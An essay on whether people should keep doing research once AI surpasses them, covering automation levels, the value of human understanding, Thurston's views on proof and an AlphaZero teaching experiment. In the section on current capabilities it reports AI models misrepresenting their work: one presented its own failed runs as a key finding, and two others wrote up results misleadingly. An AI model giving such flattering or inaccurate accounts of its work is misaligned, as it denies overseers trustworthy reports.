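# Whether humans should stay in science after superintelligence, and what role would be left for them

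## The question and what it assumes

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Research consists of many such tasks, including choosing a question, reading what others have found, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, proving theorems, and judging results. A superintelligence could therefore answer any research question sooner and better than any person. Scientists, and the societies that pay them, would have to decide whether people should go on doing research and, if so, for what purpose.

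Machines have done parts of scientific work for decades. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces this history to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. King and colleagues later designed Adam, a laboratory robot, to study the genes of yeast. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments, and revised the probability of each hypothesis as data came in. King considers Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself through such cycles.

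Adam could complete the cycle alone, but it hadn't put biologists out of science, because people had picked the field, supplied the background knowledge and built the robot. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University (NYU), draws this distinction between weak science automation, in which people keep important roles in research however much of the labour machines do, and strong science automation, in which people are redundant. He objects to the strong kind, and NYU's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* mentions the same concern about machines that read the literature and generate hypotheses.

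Superintelligence is easy to confuse with strong automation, but the first is a level of ability and the second is a way of arranging work. The existence of a superintelligence doesn't imply that anyone trusts it, that it shares human aims, or that it costs nothing to run. Superintelligence makes strong automation possible but not inevitable. A society could own such a machine and still reserve some decisions or problems for people.

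### Three questions that run together

Arguments about the future of human research often mix up three questions. Will research still need people? If not, should people take part anyway? And if they should, must something depend on what they do?

The answers can differ, as home gardening shows. Nobody needs a gardener's tomatoes when a nearby shop sells better ones for less, but gardening may still be worth the trouble. Now suppose a kind neighbour secretly replaces the failing plants with healthy ones from a nursery. The gardener has the same mornings outdoors and the same pride at harvest, but many people would still feel that something had gone wrong.

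Confusing these questions leads to different mistakes. One is to conclude that people have no reason to do research because research does not need them, which assumes that usefulness was their only reason. The opposite mistake is to conclude that people will keep an important role because they have a good reason to take part, when machines may leave them no such role. A third is to assume that if taking part in research is good for people, an imitation of it would be equally good.

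Whether research will need people is mostly a forecasting question about what machines will be able to do and at what price. The other two questions are about value, and no benchmark result can settle them.

### What research could be good for

Philosophers separate instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, from final value, which it has for its own sake. Money is the textbook example of instrumental value. Pleasure is the least disputed example of final value, and many people would add friendship or knowledge. An activity can have both kinds. For example, a biologist's work may lead to a vaccine and also be worth doing for the understanding it brings.

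If human research matters only because it produces cures and theorems, machines that produce more of them remove the reason for people to do it. But if a person's understanding of how the world works is good for its own sake, a machine's success does not give the person that understanding, just as one person's exercise does not make another person fit.

Machines might leave some instrumental reasons for human research intact, though, and some appeals to final value might not support it. Human research could serve ends other than results, such as keeping alive the skill people need to check what machines tell them. Someone might also hold that knowledge is finally valuable wherever it exists. A library of truths that only machines have grasped could then be as good as one that people have grasped, and the appeal to final value would give no reason to keep human researchers.

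Much therefore depends on well-being, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. On this view, research is good for a researcher if she enjoys it or what follows from it. Whether her contribution changes anything matters only through its effect on how she feels, so falsely believing that it does will not make her life worse if she never finds out.

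Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. In the standard version, she has to actually get it, not just believe she has. If a chemist wants to help cure a disease but unknowingly spends her career on work that a machine had finished years earlier, she has not gotten what she wanted, even if she dies content. Another chemist may want only an absorbing puzzle, and the same work gives her that. The theory's answer also changes if people come to want different things, as they probably would after a few decades of living beside such machines.

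Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Most of their lists include knowledge and achievement, so among theories of well-being, theirs give the strongest support to the idea that people would lose something by leaving research. But the lists differ, and theorists disagree about what each item requires. For example, it is debatable whether solving a problem counts as an achievement when a machine could have solved it in a second.

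These theories give different answers about imitation in particular, where people use the word "simulated" for two different arrangements. In one, a person gets a role that changes nothing. For example, a panel of physicists might meet every month to choose between research programmes when the machines have already started the one they judge best. The physicists put real effort into the discussion, but the outcome would be the same if they stayed at home. In the other arrangement, a machine predicts people's judgments instead of asking for them. It models the physicists from their past decisions, predicts which programme they would choose, and starts that one.

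The physicists on the panel that meets for show take part without influence, while those on the panel that a machine predicts have influence of a sort without taking part. Their influence is that the programme would have been different if their values had been different. Someone who cares only that research should follow human priorities might accept an accurate prediction and find the empty meetings pointless. Someone who cares about the physicists' working lives could find both unacceptable or, if they are a hedonist, prefer the meetings.

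### How close the assumption is in December 2026

Mathematics has come nearest. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that working with its model Claude had led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. Dozens of people compiled it within a day, several independently written checkers accepted it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations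 of fluid flow, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of NYU announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began the Riemann work with an easier version of the problem, then steered it towards a setting in which two ideas could be combined, and says that a decisive step near the end came from Claude. Because a person was still steering, this is weak automation, though of a kind that already unsettles people in the field. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes "a loss of a principal guiding light" but also hails a dawn across science.

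Models have so far fallen short of people in tests of ordinary research work. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, has been testing whether models can do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. It tested six models on 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. They warn against reading that as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria. One model running a pilot experiment set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could return no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the systems under test. Yet Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task because a model could usually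 do it acceptably in one try. In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two that top Epoch's general index of capability, and none met the employee standard. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder task. They gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-authored paper that neither had seen. After an adjustment for training speed, the better attempt reached 15% of the human method's gains, and both models wrote up their results misleadingly. Newer models had already replaced both by the time the results appeared, and Owen and Bye call the pace of progress exceptionally fast.

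The gap between these two pictures is probably due in part to how easily results can be checked. A machine can verify a proof mechanically, which gives a search for proofs a definite test of success, but no program can certify that a chart is clear or a research plan sensible. King lists other advantages that human scientists still have, including physical grounding, tacit experimental understanding, moral responsibility and a sense of which questions are important and not merely tractable. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2026) observes that people still curate the data, adjust the settings and decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation. A superintelligence would by definition have skills such as curating data and handling apparatus. Moral responsibility is harder to class as a skill at which a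 machine could surpass us, and the same may be true of deciding which explanations are satisfactory. So the assumption of superior machines is false today, and even if it came true, it would not eliminate every item on these lists.

### Whether the questions would run out

A simpler possible answer is that science has no end. In *Science with ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Hamid imagines an alien species that thinks much faster than humans and has far more powerful equipment, and is confident that even these aliens would not have figured everything out. Hamid believes that the universe is endlessly complex and that any mind at any time faces questions it has not solved and cannot solve without effort, but calls this a belief that logic cannot prove. Hamid also argues, without relying on that belief, that a superintelligence's particular algorithms and limited energy supply would cap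 its performance even while it improved itself.

The argument from limits is the stronger of the two. A machine with finite energy will have answered only finitely many questions by any given date, and arithmetic alone contains infinitely many. But sums that nobody has done are no comfort to a scientist. Hamid wants an endless supply of deep and interesting problems, and the case for that depends on the belief about the universe.

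Even if some scientific questions remain open after superintelligence, they leave nothing in particular for people to do unless people can answer them sooner or more cheaply than the machine. Some will be open because they are too hard for the machine, and except in rare cases of luck, those will also be too hard for people, who are worse researchers. Others will be open because nobody has used the machine on them yet. People could work on those, but only until somebody has the machine solve them.

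Economists can reply with the principle of comparative advantage. A party that is worse at everything can still contribute by taking the jobs where its disadvantage is smallest, which frees the better party for the rest. Hamid's superintelligence has limited energy, so its time is scarce, and human work on lesser problems might add to the total output. This argument holds only while the machine's time is scarce and human help saves more of that time than it uses. The machine could easily spend longer checking, correcting and translating a human result than it would spend solving the problem afresh. Even where the argument holds, it leaves people with the lesser problems, and so with less important roles than those expected under weak automation.

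Hamid argues that the machine's journey never ends, then asks whether people can join it or whether it is "just a solitary ride". Hamid concludes that they can join, because science is much more about understanding than about producing results. This argument for a human role does not depend on unsolved problems either.

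## Human understanding as an aim of science

Hamid's claim that science is much more about understanding than about results needs an argument, because a society whose machines supply every result might be content with the results. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) offers one. Hoda Heidari works on machine learning and Aydin Mohseni on philosophy, both at Carnegie Mellon University. They begin with an imaginary oracle that responds correctly to requests such as a vaccine against a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture. It doesn't explain its answers, and people may be unable to work out the explanations themselves.

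Heidari and Mohseni think people should use the answers. They also think something would be missing from a world that relied on them, since nobody could explain why the vaccine works or carry on if the oracle disappeared. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that, at the main tasks of science, AI makes fewer errors than human researchers, shows less bias and works more efficiently.
2. One indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding of the world, which people pursue in the service of human ends and values.
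3. Knowledge that merely exists somewhere, or that people can merely put to use, does not achieve this aim.
4. So research should remain human-led even when AI produces reliable knowledge better than people do, and people may use AI wherever it does not erode the aim.

The supposition about AI is a concession to the other side. Many defences of human researchers list the mistakes that machines make, and those defences fail once machines stop making them. Heidari and Mohseni want a defence that would still hold then. They concede only that the AI is competent, and make no assumption about whether it will act on human values.

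Heidari and Mohseni's argument depends mostly on their claim about the aim of science. They call understanding one indispensable aim, alongside prediction, intervention and the accumulation of knowledge. They allow that another aim may take priority in a particular case, such as when people would die because of a delay, but they deny that the other aims could permanently replace understanding.

History alone cannot establish that. According to *Automating science* (2026), an essay from a French biophysics laboratory, science began in the 16th century as a leisure activity for curious people who were wealthy or sponsored, and governments now fund it to support economic growth and policy decisions. If the purpose of science has shifted once, it can shift again, and a finance ministry might find the oracle sufficient for its purposes. Heidari and Mohseni therefore need reasons to value understanding,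 and they give three. Understanding is valuable in its own right. It lets a community anticipate and correct failures, including failures of the machines it relies on. It is also a condition of self-government, because people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. If someone could verify that the machines were reliable and shared human aims, the second reason would carry less weight, as they concede, but the other two would be unaffected.

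### What a community has to be able to do

Heidari and Mohseni define durable collective human understanding as a human community's shared grasp of "how and why the world works". People demonstrate this grasp by explaining, predicting and contesting claims about the world. The community's members hold it between them and maintain it by passing the ability on to new members.

Heidari and Mohseni divide this understanding into three dimensions. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, its assumptions, the methods behind it and its limitations. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. Capability retention is the community's ability to keep exercising its skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system. An immunologist who can explain how the oracle's vaccine works has comprehension. She and her colleagues have critical assessment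 if they could also find a fault in the claim that the vaccine is safe, and they have retained the capability if they could still develop vaccines without the oracle. Heidari and Mohseni expect that people will often still achieve comprehension, but that heavy reliance on AI will more easily erode the other two.

Because the understanding is collective, no single person has to grasp everything. Heidari and Mohseni still require that human members grasp the parts and that the community as a whole be able to check and contest the result, because the group's understanding would be empty if no member had to grasp anything.

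Making scientific understanding last takes more than an archive. *Automating science* gives the example of chemistry, which nobody can learn from books alone. Students also have to handle chemicals and work beside an experienced chemist, because much of what they need to understand the books is know-how that nobody has managed to write down. If every chemist died, nobody could make sense of the surviving books.

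### Knowledge without understanding

The argument relies on a distinction from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, between knowing why something is so and understanding why. Suppose a pilot tells the passengers their plane is late because of a fault in the bleed-air system. If the pilot is reliable, a passenger now knows why the plane is late and can tell her family, but she does not understand why unless she has some idea of what bleed air does.

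Philosophers call this kind of knowledge testimony because it comes from someone else's word. Heidari and Mohseni adopt the view in Pritchard's *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009) that testimony can supply knowledge but not understanding, because understanding is a cognitive achievement that requires inquirers to grasp the matter themselves. People who relied on the oracle for everything would always be in the passenger's position. *Knowing the answer, understanding and epistemic value* (Pritchard 2008) had already defended two claims that the argument needs, namely that understanding has a distinctive value which knowledge lacks and that it is the proper goal of inquiry.

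Pritchard argues that understanding is more valuable than knowledge because achievements are valuable in general, and understanding is always an achievement, whereas knowledge sometimes is not. Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, objects that coming to understand something need not be an achievement. A good diagram of a lock can make the mechanism plain at a glance. The objection would matter more in a world with superhuman teachers, who might make much understanding nearly effortless. If Whiting is right, such understanding would need some other source of value. Heidari and Mohseni could look for one, or rely instead on correction and self-government, which don't depend on how hard anyone worked to understand.

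Philosophers also disagree about what scientific progress is. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. Finnur Dellsén replies that it progresses when scientists come to grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world. Receiving predictions from the oracle doesn't meet Dellsén's standard, because the people who consult it don't grasp how to make them. While people did all the research, the two accounts usually agreed, since whoever established a result generally had some idea of why it held. They disagree about the oracle's answers. Each new answer is progress on Bird's account, but on the account that Heidari and Mohseni adopt from Dellsén, it is potential progress until somebody can explain it, criticise it and build on it.

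They distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is a claim that someone has checked by methods the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. The Riemann proof became a verified finding once independent checkers had accepted it, but no proof checker can determine how well mathematicians understand it.

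An opponent can accept all of these distinctions and still prefer the oracle. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) defends the view that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, produces scientific knowledge even though it does not reveal the principles behind its success. The paper draws on Bird's anti-individualist account, on which scientific knowledge does not depend just on what individual scientists know. Heidari and Mohseni do not have to dispute this, because they also call the oracle's answers knowledge. But someone who thinks science should aim only at knowledge in this sense will not object to the oracle's world. The dispute is then about whether people would have reason to regret a future with more knowledge and less understanding, which is a question of value.

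### What proofs are for

Mathematics offers the clearest test of whether understanding is a separate aim from establishing truth, because a proof can establish that a theorem is true without showing anyone why. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medalist William Thurston rejects the question of how mathematicians prove theorems because it presupposes that progress consists of proving theorems. He asks instead how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics.

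One of Thurston's examples is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation, and the proof was controversial. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. Mathematicians knew it was, but they still wanted a proof they could understand. He saw the same desire for understanding in people new to computers, who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that a list of answers isn't what they wanted.

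Understanding in Thurston's sense is also hard to write down. A student can think of a derivative in several ways, including as the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed, or the best linear approximation to a function near a point. Thurston recalled working hard to absorb each of these and reconcile it with the others. Translating them into precise formal definitions tends to erase the differences between them, so a correct formal text can lose much of what its author understood.

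As a young man, Thurston worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and proved dramatic theorems so fast that he could not find the time to write them all up. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and mathematicians advised one another not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought interesting questions remained. He blamed his papers, which recorded conclusions without the background needed to follow them, and his own mistaken belief that other people wanted answers. He decided that they wanted "personal understanding" and credit for theorems. By 1994 he thought that few mathematicians understood foliations nearly as well as the experts of that earlier time had.

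When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to communicate how he actually thought. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people and explained the same proof differently to different audiences. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) reports that he saw a school that shared his geometric vision gradually grow, and quotes his remark that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding.

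The foliations episode is a small-scale precedent for the oracle. A far superior prover entered a field and quickly produced correct results, and the community's understanding shrank. It is one case, though, told by the person at its centre. The role of credit also complicates it, since some of the people who left may have been able to follow the theorems but seen none left for them to prove.

Thurston also wrote that formal, computer-checkable proofs were for the present out of reach and mostly irrelevant. They are now within reach, and in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, Srivastava (2026) restates Thurston's view for a discipline in which AI has settled two of the Millennium Prize Problems. Srivastava, an algebraist at Saint Louis University, distinguishes truth as a verdict, which is knowing that a statement holds, from truth as insight, which is understanding why it must. If a machine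 had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but would still have had to discover the ideas about modularity that made the real proof important. Similarly, in Srivastava's own field, William Leavitt constructed algebras in 1962 in which the usual notion of rank breaks down, and about four decades later mathematicians recognised them as the simplest members of a large family that simple diagrams describe. Leavitt's theorem was already proved, but the later work explained what he had found.

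These cases show that knowing whether a claim is true can come separately from understanding why, but they do not show that people must supply the understanding. Finding the concept that makes a strange result look natural is part of research, and a superintelligence would by definition do it better. A machine that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could also have worked out modularity and written a clear textbook about it. Srivastava's point that understanding "has to be rebuilt in each mind" holds up better, because even with a clear textbook, readers have to do that rebuilding themselves.

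Some mathematicians don't share Thurston's priorities. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked his essay, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994). They wrote that understanding comes on many levels, that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience, and that his analysis might suit other sciences better than mathematics. In *As Thurston Says*, Hanna and Larvor observe that philosophers and educators have cited the essay hundreds of times, and they contrast it with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians whose work with computers suggests a very different picture of the subject. Thurston's testimony is good evidence that many mathematicians want understanding, but it can't establish what proofs are for.

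### Trust in other people's understanding

Nobody understands more than a small part of what they believe, and this is the critics' first reply to Heidari and Mohseni. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) says he believes that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence, and that relativity is correct without being able to follow the mathematics. He argues that such beliefs are rational. If an expert has good reasons for a claim, and a layman has good reasons to think the expert does, then the layman has good reasons to believe the claim, even if he could never understand the evidence. Denying this would lead to the paradox that individuals' beliefs become less rational as their culture learns more. Hardwig adds that someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

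Scientists already rely on one another for expertise they lack. *Automating science* points out that biologists who analyse data are rarely trained statisticians. Relying on an oracle may look like another example of this ordinary practice.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people depend on a human expert, someone in the community still has the understanding, and others can question the expert and hold the expert to account. When no human understands the answer, the community lacks that understanding. Hardwig's own analysis partly supports this, because he says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. He was writing about human experts, but his argument would also allow the chain to end with a machine that has the evidence.

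Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely accepted view that modern collaborative science needs trust and not mere reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. AI systems whose workings people cannot inspect do not fit this view. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2. He argues that researchers can use the network without trusting it or knowing what it has learned, as long as they have evidence that it is reliable for the purpose at hand and trust the people who gathered that evidence.

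Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but insist that understanding is a separate aim. That answer will persuade only readers who already accept the aim. Hardwig and Ortmann establish that people could rely on the oracle without being irrational. If such people had lost something, it would not be good grounds for their beliefs.

### Machines that understand

Another reply is that a scientific community needs members who understand, but those members may not have to be human. If AI systems can generate, explain and criticise scientific claims, perhaps their understanding should count as part of the community's.

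Heidari and Mohseni's answer is partly true by definition, since a machine's understanding is not human understanding. Their substantive claim is that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when humans have it. If machines understood the world and people did not, people might be able to control nature but could not explain, predict or contest what was happening to them. Heidari and Mohseni do not rule out AI members of scientific communities, which decide who belongs and who can bear responsibility, and have changed their minds about both before. But today's systems have no reputation at stake in their claims and cannot be sanctioned as a colleague can. Heidari and Mohseni also leave open whether AI systems might someday have ends of their own that science should serve.

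The word "only" is too strong. An honest machine that understood a vaccine could serve a human end by warning people of a side effect, much as a good doctor protects a patient who knows no medicine. The claim is more plausible for self-government. A public that heeds the machine's warnings may be safe, but it isn't governing itself if it has no way to disagree.

Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen whose programs design quantum experiments, and Heather Champion, a philosopher of science, also imagine an oracle in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026). Theirs correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics, and they agree that scientists would not be satisfied with it. Heidari and Mohseni tie understanding to people, but Krenn and Champion want to define it, along with curiosity, surprise and creativity, in terms that apply equally to people and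 machines. Programmers could then build artificial scientists that pursue these aims directly.

Krenn and Champion borrow their definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists can understand a phenomenon, on this definition, if there is an intelligible theory of it, meaning one whose characteristic consequences they can recognise qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gases can tell that a sealed can may burst in a fire without working out the pressure. The definition refers to an observable ability, not a private feeling of insight, so a machine could in principle meet it. But the phrase "without exact calculation" is hard to apply to an algorithm, so Krenn and Champion turned the definition into a test of teaching. It resembles the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing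 with both. They admit that their test can't be run on a large scale, and they are still looking for a measure of understanding that a computer could calculate.

The programme has already helped people understand. Krenn's earlier software found experimental designs that worked, but physicists usually needed weeks to see why. His group then wrote Theseus, a program that represents experiments as graphs and prunes them to their simplest form. They were led to this by De Regt's idea that people show understanding when they apply an insight to new situations. In one case the researchers looked at Theseus's solution for producing entangled quantum states, recognised the structure that made it work, and extended it to more complex states.

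In *Science Needs Scientists*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu draws the opposite lesson from the same philosopher, de Regt. Georgescu quotes his view that theories are intelligible when scientists have the skills to use them fruitfully, and concludes that understanding still depends on human investigators. Two readers who commented on the essay were unconvinced, and one asked why another layer of AI tools, built to apply the discoveries fruitfully, would not also make the theories intelligible.

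The readers are right that the definition calls for skilled users without requiring them to be human. Anyone who wants to keep people involved in science therefore has to explain why human understanding matters, as Heidari and Mohseni do by appealing to intrinsic value and self-government. Krenn and Champion call for a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries to people, set exercises and track what its students had understood. They do not claim that a science understood only by machines would be good enough.

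### Understanding that people have already lost

Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Science has kept working despite these losses, so a critic may suspect that Heidari and Mohseni are simply attached to the way people happen to do science now.

They reply that understanding is a matter of degree and that the direction of change is what matters. They also see two differences between earlier losses and the one they fear. When physicists stopped building their own instruments, the understanding usually passed to specialists and toolmakers, whom they could still question, but AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can carry out the whole cycle, including the criticism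 that people would otherwise use to catch its errors. Mathematicians came to accept the four-colour proof, for example, partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. An AI's proof may have no strategy that any human has understood.

By Thurston's account, what the experts knew about foliations did not pass to another group of specialists, and most of it faded. Mathematics as a whole survived that easily. Losses of the kind that Heidari and Mohseni fear have happened before in single fields, and communities have recovered or managed without the lost knowledge. Losing understanding in many fields at once, with nobody in neighbouring fields able to help rebuild it, would be new. That is a reason to worry more about the scale of automation than about any particular use of it.

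### Understanding without discovery

Heidari and Mohseni conclude that research should remain human-led. Their case for understanding, taken alone, supports only the weaker claim that some people should understand what science has found. People can understand a great deal that they did not discover. Srivastava observes that a student comes to know a theorem by working through an old proof. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help, and they want institutions to treat turning verified findings into understood ones as research in its own right. A community could do all of this even if machines produced every new result. To show that people should also lead research, Heidari and Mohseni need their separate argument that people should choose the questions and judge what the answers mean.

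Capability retention doesn't close the gap, because the definition requires a community that could make discoveries but doesn't require science to get its discoveries from that community. For proofs that come from AI, Heidari and Mohseni ask that mathematicians be able to reproduce the argument without the machine and extend its methods to new problems. Extending a method to a new problem is discovery, but people can keep up that ability by practising on questions that a machine has already answered, as students do.

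The definition also doesn't specify how many people must understand. A few thousand scholars who could together explain, test and teach the machines' findings might satisfy it, with everyone else in the position of Hardwig's layman. The self-government argument requires more people to understand, because citizens who could not question the scholars would have only a little more control than if they had to take the oracle's word.

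Preserving human understanding may still require leaving people something to discover. Krenn and Champion ask what would motivate scientists whose role had sunk from "active explorer to passive student". Foliation theory lost its students while much of it remained to be understood, partly because they no longer expected to prove anything important there. If people learn a difficult field mainly in the hope of adding to it, a community that discovered nothing could fail to attract new members.

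## Whether people could follow a superior machine's science

A community could value understanding and keep its students, yet still fail to understand what its machines found. Some results may be too difficult for any human mind, however well a machine explains them. Others may be easy enough to follow but so numerous that people can study only a few. More readers or shorter explanations would help people get through more of the easier results, but wouldn't bring the hardest ones within human understanding.

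### Results beyond any human mind

In *Catching crumbs from the table*, a short story in *Nature* written as an editorial from the future, Chiang (2000) imagines science that is extremely hard for humans to follow. A gene therapy given before birth has produced "metahumans", who share their discoveries through a neural transfer that ordinary brains can't receive. Journals for humans print translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant readers, and no human has submitted original research for 25 years. The remaining scientists have turned to hermeneutics, or interpretation. Some decipher the translated papers. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physical principles behind them, or point detectors at a metahuman collider under the Gobi Desert and argue about the readings.

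Although it is not evidence, Chiang's story suggests that people might understand some of a superior intelligence's science without understanding all of it. His interpreters make progress, and experiments confirm their reading of some decade-old papers on genetics. Human readers may struggle partly because the metahumans make little effort to teach them. The metahumans publish in the medium that suits them and tend to be unaware of human concerns. A society that controlled its superintelligence could at least ask it to teach people.

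As Boesch explains in *More-than-human science*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which people hand parts of research to computers, from an automated scenario, in which computers take it over completely because their abilities far exceed ours. Boesch places today's science at an advanced hybrid stage. The automated scenario, which is close to what Togelius calls strong automation, concerns who does the work, and people might still be able to follow the results of a machine that works alone. Boesch separately raises the harder possibility that machines might learn things human brains cannot understand.

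In *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, a doctoral thesis that opens with Chiang's story, Norelli (2023) denies that such knowledge would be science. Norelli defines science as "the art of explaining nature to humans", so nothing beyond human language qualifies. This settles the matter only by definition. If a machine designed a drug from facts that nobody could follow, refusing to call its work science would not help anyone understand the drug. Norelli makes a more useful point that language grows as people find new things to express. For example, physicists in 1600 had no word for entropy, which undergraduates now learn to calculate with.

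It's hard to say what a mathematical result beyond human understanding would be, because a patient person could check any single step of a formal proof by hand. But someone who checks every step can still miss the point of the proof, just as a beginner can confirm that every move in a chess game was legal without seeing what the players were trying to do. To understand a proof, people need ideas that organise its steps and that a human mind can hold, and such ideas may not always exist. Logicians have known since Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s that, in a given formal system, even the shortest proofs of some short theorems are enormously long.

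### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

Chess is a good place to look for ideas that only a machine has, because machines have outplayed the best people for decades and anyone can measure whether a player has improved. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters such ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess without studying any human games.

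AlphaZero chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuations it preferred with worse ones from the same search, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that consistently separated the two. They represented each pattern as a vector, a list of numbers, and treated it as a candidate concept. They then applied two filters:

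- **Teachability.** They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage discarded 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

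The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first attempted puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no explanation in words, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

All four solved more puzzles after the lesson. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the others went from 4 to 7 of 12, from 3 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

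In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop further forward than the square where most players would put it, which provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to that square. The advanced pawn leaves the opponent's king slightly exposed, so AlphaZero can soundly sacrifice its queen a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

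Results from four players can support the modest claim that people can learn at least some ideas that a superhuman machine found and they had missed, but only if the players improved because they learned those ideas. Schut and colleagues checked that their artificial pupil learned much less from randomly chosen positions, but they describe no such comparison for the grandmasters. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, though they think players this experienced already do so. They call the result only a "proof of concept".

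The experiment also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that another network could learn quickly. Many of the discarded candidates may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but some may have been hard to teach. Even after their lesson, some of the best players in history missed more than half of the puzzles.

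The players learned to find moves, which is only part of understanding as Heidari and Mohseni define it. The method doesn't describe concepts in words, so Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves, and they warn that these may not capture the concepts' full depth. A community whose members could play the right move but not explain or dispute it would still be some way from understanding the finding.

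AlphaZero may have been unusually easy to learn from. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of AlphaZero's internal representations correspond closely to human chess concepts, though nobody had taught it any. A different network that plays at grandmaster level gives less reason for optimism. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's early layers encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play. Stronger machines may share fewer concepts with the people trying to learn from them. In chess, people and machines at least have the same board and rules. Schut and colleagues note that in other fields people may need new language before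 they can learn anything from a machine.

### More results than people can study

Even if every result were teachable, people would still need time to learn it, whereas a computer can verify a finding without taking up anyone's time. Heidari and Mohseni predict that if AI output grows faster than people can absorb it, the share of verified findings that people understand will fall. They suggest treating the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of how dependent a field is on AI, and letting each field decide how large a gap it will accept.

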